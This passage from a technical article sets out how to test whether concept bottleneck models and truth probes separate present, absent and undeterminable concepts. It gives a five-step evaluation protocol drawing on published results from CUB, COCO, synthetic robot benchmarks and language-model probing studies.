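They instead class a statement as true for the model if its support reaches a threshold, false if the support for its negation does, and neither if both fall short. As examples of "neither", they use statements they wrote about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

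The sAwMIL method trains three linear probes that separately detect "true", "false" and "neither", then converts their scores into probabilities. It also selects which words to use. "The city of Riga is in Latvia" only becomes true or false at the last word, so the method looks for the signal there and treats the earlier words as carrying none. A final step, conformal prediction, returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. A set with only "neither" means the model lacks knowledge, while a set with both "true" and "false" means the two can't be distinguished from the probes' scores. An empty set means the statement is too unusual to classify.

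Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad studied 16 language models and found a signal for "neither" that was distinct from the signals for "true" and "false". The "true" and "false" signals were also not mirror images of each other. Common probes did not find a reliable direction for truth that transferred between settings, and they sometimes did worse than prompting the model directly.

The third probe may partly respond to strange spelling, since an invented name like "Staakess" is an unfamiliar word as well as an unknown city. A real city that the model never encountered in training would be a harder case, but such examples are difficult to collect because, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out, people seldom know which facts a model hasn't seen.

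For visual concepts, the examples already exist. A builder could use CUB's photographs to train three probes on a frozen image network, one for black wings, one for wings of other colours and one for wings that annotators marked as "not visible". Nobody would then have to infer from an activation near zero whether a wing was hidden. If the training labels kept the two cases apart, the conformal step might also return "cannot tell" for the cushions and both "outdoors" and "not outdoors" for the covered terrace.

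## Testing whether a model separates the three states

No design guarantees that a trained model separates weakly supported, negated and unknown concepts, so builders have to test for it. The usual measure is concept accuracy, the share of image-concept pairs on which the encoder's yes or no matches the label. It doesn't allow "cannot tell" as an answer, so it can't test whether a model separates unknown concepts from the other two kinds. It also doesn't show that the encoder detects the concept in the image. As Saralajew and colleagues point out, an encoder that recognises the species could score 100% on CUB's species-level labels by outputting each species' typical features.

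The five steps below test what concept accuracy does not measure. Some later steps reuse photographs from earlier ones, so it helps to follow them in order.

### Step 1: label a test set with three answers

For every input and concept in the test set, people record whether the concept is present, absent or impossible to determine. CUB's raw annotations include a "not visible" label, but only one worker labelled each photograph, so several people should relabel the test images. Each species should appear with the relevant part visible in some images and hidden in others, because otherwise an encoder could predict the correct label just by recognising the species.

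A model with a single activation per concept needs a rule that turns the activation into one of three answers. The tester can choose two cut-offs on separate validation data and count any activation between them as "cannot tell". If no pair of cut-offs works, the activation doesn't distinguish unknown concepts from the rest.

The table shows an invented example with 1,000 image-concept pairs.

| People's answer | Model: present | Model: absent | Model: cannot tell |
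|---|---|---|---|
| Present (200) | 170 | 30 | 0 |
| Absent (600) | 20 | 580 | 0 |
| Cannot be determined (200) | 0 | 200 | 0 |

If the dataset stores undeterminable cases as 0, binary accuracy is 95%, because 170 + 580 + 200 of the 1,000 pairs count as correct. Excluding those cases gives 750 of 800, or 94%. You can't tell from either figure that the model predicted "absent" for every undeterminable case. About a quarter of its 810 "absent" predictions lack evidence, so a "not outdoors" explanation would be unfounded about that often. The tester should therefore report the share of correct predictions in each row, here 85%, 97% and 0%.

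Published accuracies are similar to the one in this example. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) measured concept accuracies of 95% or 96% on CUB for five of the six models they trained with concept labels. These accuracies depend heavily on species-level labels. When Saralajew and colleagues trained and scored a CEM on per-image labels instead, its concept accuracy fell from 94.9% to 79.8%. Its AUC was only 0.67, so much of the remaining accuracy probably came from concepts that are usually absent.

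Weak evidence doesn't need a fourth row if annotators also record how certain they are. Photographs that only slightly support a concept, like the one of the sunroom, should on average get activations above the base rate but below those of clear cases.

### Step 2: hide the part that shows the concept

The next test covers the region a concept depends on and compares the activation before and after. If the wings in a photograph are black and the tester covers them, there are three possible results:

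- The activation moves to the base rate, or a separate "unknown" output rises. The model was using the wings and registers that they are missing.
- The activation stays high. The model is inferring the colour from other parts of the bird or from its species.
- The activation drops to the level the model gives to brown wings. The model treats a wing it can't see as a wing that isn't black.

For a rare concept, the base rate and "absent" are both close to zero, so the tester should compare logits. It also helps to cover brown wings. An encoder that treats "not seen" as "absent" will keep the concept's activation near zero, while one that represents missing evidence will raise it to the base rate.

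Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* On CUB, they blacked out the area around a body part, up to 30% of the image's width from the part's centre, and measured how much the activations of that part's concepts changed. They then repeated the measurement with an unrelated part blacked out. On COCO's everyday scenes, they covered whole objects. The table gives the average change with the relevant part covered, followed by the change with an unrelated part covered.

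| Model | CUB | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.113 / 0.107 | 0.144 / 0.095 |
| CEM | 0.035 / 0.034 | 0.024 / 0.020 |
| ProbCBM | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.024 / 0.008 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.053 / 0.052 | – |

On CUB, covering the part a concept describes had barely more effect than covering a different part. Raman and colleagues also looked at tail concepts that the model predicted with at least 75% confidence. They expected a mask to push these predictions towards 50%, but even large masks changed them little. They suspect that the model infers the tail's colour from the chest, perhaps because the tail is labelled in some training photographs where it is hidden.

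As with the Black Tern's hidden wings, such an inference can be reasonable, but it misleads a user who takes "white tail" to describe what the photograph shows. Concept accuracy can't reveal the problem. Raman and colleagues prove that a predictor can reach a low error on one concept using only the others if the concepts are correlated strongly enough.

Their measure averages the size of each change and ignores its direction, so it cannot show whether a model treats a covered shape's concepts as unknown or absent. In their synthetic images, each position holds either a square or a triangle, and covering a shape changed a CBM's activations for it by 0.500 on average. An encoder would produce this figure if it moved both activations to 0.5, but also if it set both to 0, because one would fall by 1 and the other would not change. Testers should therefore report the final activations as well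 as the size of the changes.

For each concept labelled present, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the image it describes and measured how far the concept's activation fell. For a CEM the average drop was 0.034, only 0.017 more than with a random mask, although the blur changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. The drop was much larger (0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1) for a model that computed each concept from a small patch, but mostly when the blur covered the head.

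If a model has a separate measure of uncertainty, the tester has to check that too. ProbCBM's activations barely changed when Raman and colleagues applied their masks, but in a test by ProbCBM's developers, covering the middle of a photograph usually raised the model's uncertainty.

Black patches are unusual in photographs, and *What is Missing?* notes that whatever fills the gap may introduce new concepts. Raman and colleagues got similar results when they filled the gap with average pixel values, which is somewhat reassuring. Photographs in which the bird's pose hides the part are a better check, and step 1 already supplies them.

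To avoid such artefacts, Alshami and colleagues replace masks with SUB, a set of synthetic bird images in which one attribute is substituted for another. The six models they tested detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of cases, which is below chance, and no longer detected the old one in 50% to 61%. Both scores are necessary because an encoder that marked every attribute absent would get 0% on the first and 100% on the second. Each image shows a definite replacement, so the test covers present and absent concepts but not unknown ones.

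### Step 3: compare a denial with silence

In text, the tester can remove evidence without leaving a masked patch. The test needs three versions of the same passage: one that affirms the concept, one that denies it and one that doesn't mention it. If the encoder gives the same activation when the concept is denied and when it isn't mentioned, it treats an unmentioned concept as absent. If it gives the same activation when the concept is affirmed and when it is denied, it is responding to the concept's name and ignoring the negation, as CLIP often does with captions.

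The synthetic benchmark from Skirzyński and colleagues contains suitable material for this test. Its fictional robots, called Glorps and Drents, have features such as antennae, knees and pointy feet. A program lists each robot's features, and captions describe them in one of three styles, from simple templates ("antennae false") to a language model's prose ("There are no antennae if you're looking"). In some captions, the language model had to describe a feature only in general terms, such as "it has feet", or leave it out.

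A tester still has to change the answer key for captions that don't mention antennae. The program records whether each robot has them, but someone who reads only the caption doesn't know, so the correct answer is "cannot tell". The omission isn't evidence about the robot either, because the experimenters chose what to leave out, so the right probability is the base rate, adjusted for any other features that correlate with antennae. In real reports, people mention what they find notable, so an omission can be evidence of absence.

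The benchmark can also delete concept labels from the training data. In the random setting, every label has the same probability $p$ of being deleted. In the value-dependent setting, the probability is $1.5p$ if the concept is present and $0.5p$ if it is absent. Training then masks the missing labels. In the value-dependent setting with $p = 0.4$, 40% of the "present" labels and 80% of the "absent" labels remain, so a masked encoder learns half the true odds and should output 33% for a concept whose true probability is 50%. At $p = 2/3$, no "present" labels remain. Because the tester sets these rates, the tester can calculate this shift, and any error beyond it must have another cause.

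Skirzyński and colleagues report no results for the captions or the deleted labels. Their image experiments include a related case, in which some robots have foot types missing from the training data. The label depends on whether the foot is pointy, and six correct zeros, each negating one foot shape, leave that unknown. Over four training runs, a CEM correctly classified about 91% of robots with familiar feet and 76% of those with unfamiliar ones.

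CREDENCE's test on restaurant reviews is the closest published test on real text. The model's ambiguity output tracked how often annotators answered "can't tell", but the test didn't directly compare reviews that deny a concept with reviews that don't mention it.

### Step 4: declare the concept absent, then withdraw it

The first three steps test the encoder. To test the label predictor, the tester takes one input and records the label's probability after declaring a concept present, declaring it absent and withdrawing it. The two declarations should move the probability in the directions an expert expects, and withdrawal should give a probability between the other two. Averaging the outputs for present and absent guarantees an in-between result, but a trained "unknown" input doesn't. If hidden legs usually mean a duck on water, withdrawing the legs could make "duck" more probable than either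 declaration does.

The robots are useful here because the correct answer is known. Under one of the benchmark's rules, the probability that a robot is a Glorp is

$$\sigma\big(4.2\,(2 + 5\cdot\text{closed mouth} + 8\cdot\text{pointy feet} - 5\cdot\text{knees})\big).$$

A robot with an open mouth and flat feet is almost certainly a Glorp if it has no knees and almost certainly a Drent if it does. Half of such robots have knees, so withdrawing "knees" should give a 50% probability of Glorp. A label predictor that follows the rule exactly but receives 0.5 for "knees" returns $\sigma(-2.1)$, or 11%, which would wrongly suggest a Drent.

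Skirzyński and colleagues tested only definite corrections, but they included a relevant control. They rounded the model's own concept predictions to yes or no and entered them as if a person had supplied them. On the robots selected for correction, this lowered a CEM's accuracy by 16.4 percentage points, while entering the true answers raised it by 18.0. The control had no effect on an ordinary CBM with yes-or-no activations. Replacing an activation can therefore affect the label even if the answer stays the same, so a tester should compare each declaration with this control as well as with the untouched prediction.

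The other finding is that ProbCBM's concept detector did no better than chance on two of the three concepts in the rule above, and its vectors for "present" and "absent" were nearly identical. Correcting up to three concepts left its accuracy at about 87%, the share of the more common robot, while an ordinary CBM improved from 84% to 97%. A tester who set such a concept to present and then to absent would quickly see that the label stays the same.

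Correcting concepts to definitely present or absent can also reduce accuracy on real photographs. On 25 of CUB's species, correcting every concept raised the accuracy of a CBM trained on human annotations from 39.6% to 70.6%, but lowered that of a label-free CBM from 84.8% to 44.5%. The comparison comes from a single training run. Part of the drop may be due to the values used to correct the label-free model, which were the 5th or 95th percentile of each concept's score.

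Alshami and colleagues come closest to testing withdrawal. They mask concepts in order of their effect on the label and plot how accuracy falls. CEMs were the least sensitive to masking on all three datasets. However, accuracy could fall steeply whether the label predictor treats a masked concept as absent or as unknown, so the curve doesn't distinguish the two cases.

### Step 5: check calibration for rare and common concepts separately

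An activation can be compared with the base rate only if the encoder is calibrated, and averaging the calibration error over all concepts can hide serious errors on rare ones. Suppose an encoder outputs 0.5% for photographs that give no information about a concept with a base rate of 2%. The error is only 1.5 percentage points, but a reader who compares the odds would infer a likelihood ratio of 0.25, which is moderate evidence against the concept. At a base rate of 50%, the same error gives an output of 48.5% and a likelihood ratio of 0.94, which is practically no evidence.

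The tester can group concepts by base rate, for example below 5%, from 5% to 20% and above 20%. Within each group, among inputs whose activations fall in a given range, the average activation should match the share that show the concept. For rare concepts, the comparison should use odds. This test takes a lot of data, because a concept with a base rate of 2% appears only about 20 times in 1,000 photographs, which leaves even its base rate uncertain, between roughly 1% and 3%.

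The tester knows what is under each mask in the photographs from step 2, so they can also check whether the encoder stays calibrated when the evidence is hidden. An encoder that always outputs the base rate would pass every calibration test, so these results are meaningful only alongside the table from step 1. If the model has an "unknown" output meant as a probability, that output needs its own check. Among cases where it is near 0.7, people should have answered "cannot be determined" about 70% of the time.

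### What published evaluations cover

| Step | Closest published evaluation | Does it test "unknown"? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Three answers | Concept accuracy; the substitution scores used by Alshami and colleagues | No |
| 2. Hidden evidence | Masks from Raman and colleagues; blurring from Saralajew and colleagues; ProbCBM's covered photographs | In part: the first two read only activations, the third only uncertainty |
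| 3. Denial and silence | Captions from Skirzyński and colleagues; CREDENCE's reviews | The captions could, but have no results; the reviews do, without matched denials |
| 4. Absent and withdrawn | Corrections by Skirzyński and colleagues; masking curves from Alshami and colleagues | No: neither compares the two interventions |
| 5. Calibration by base rate | None of the evaluations above; Skirzyński and colleagues calibrate only label probabilities | No |
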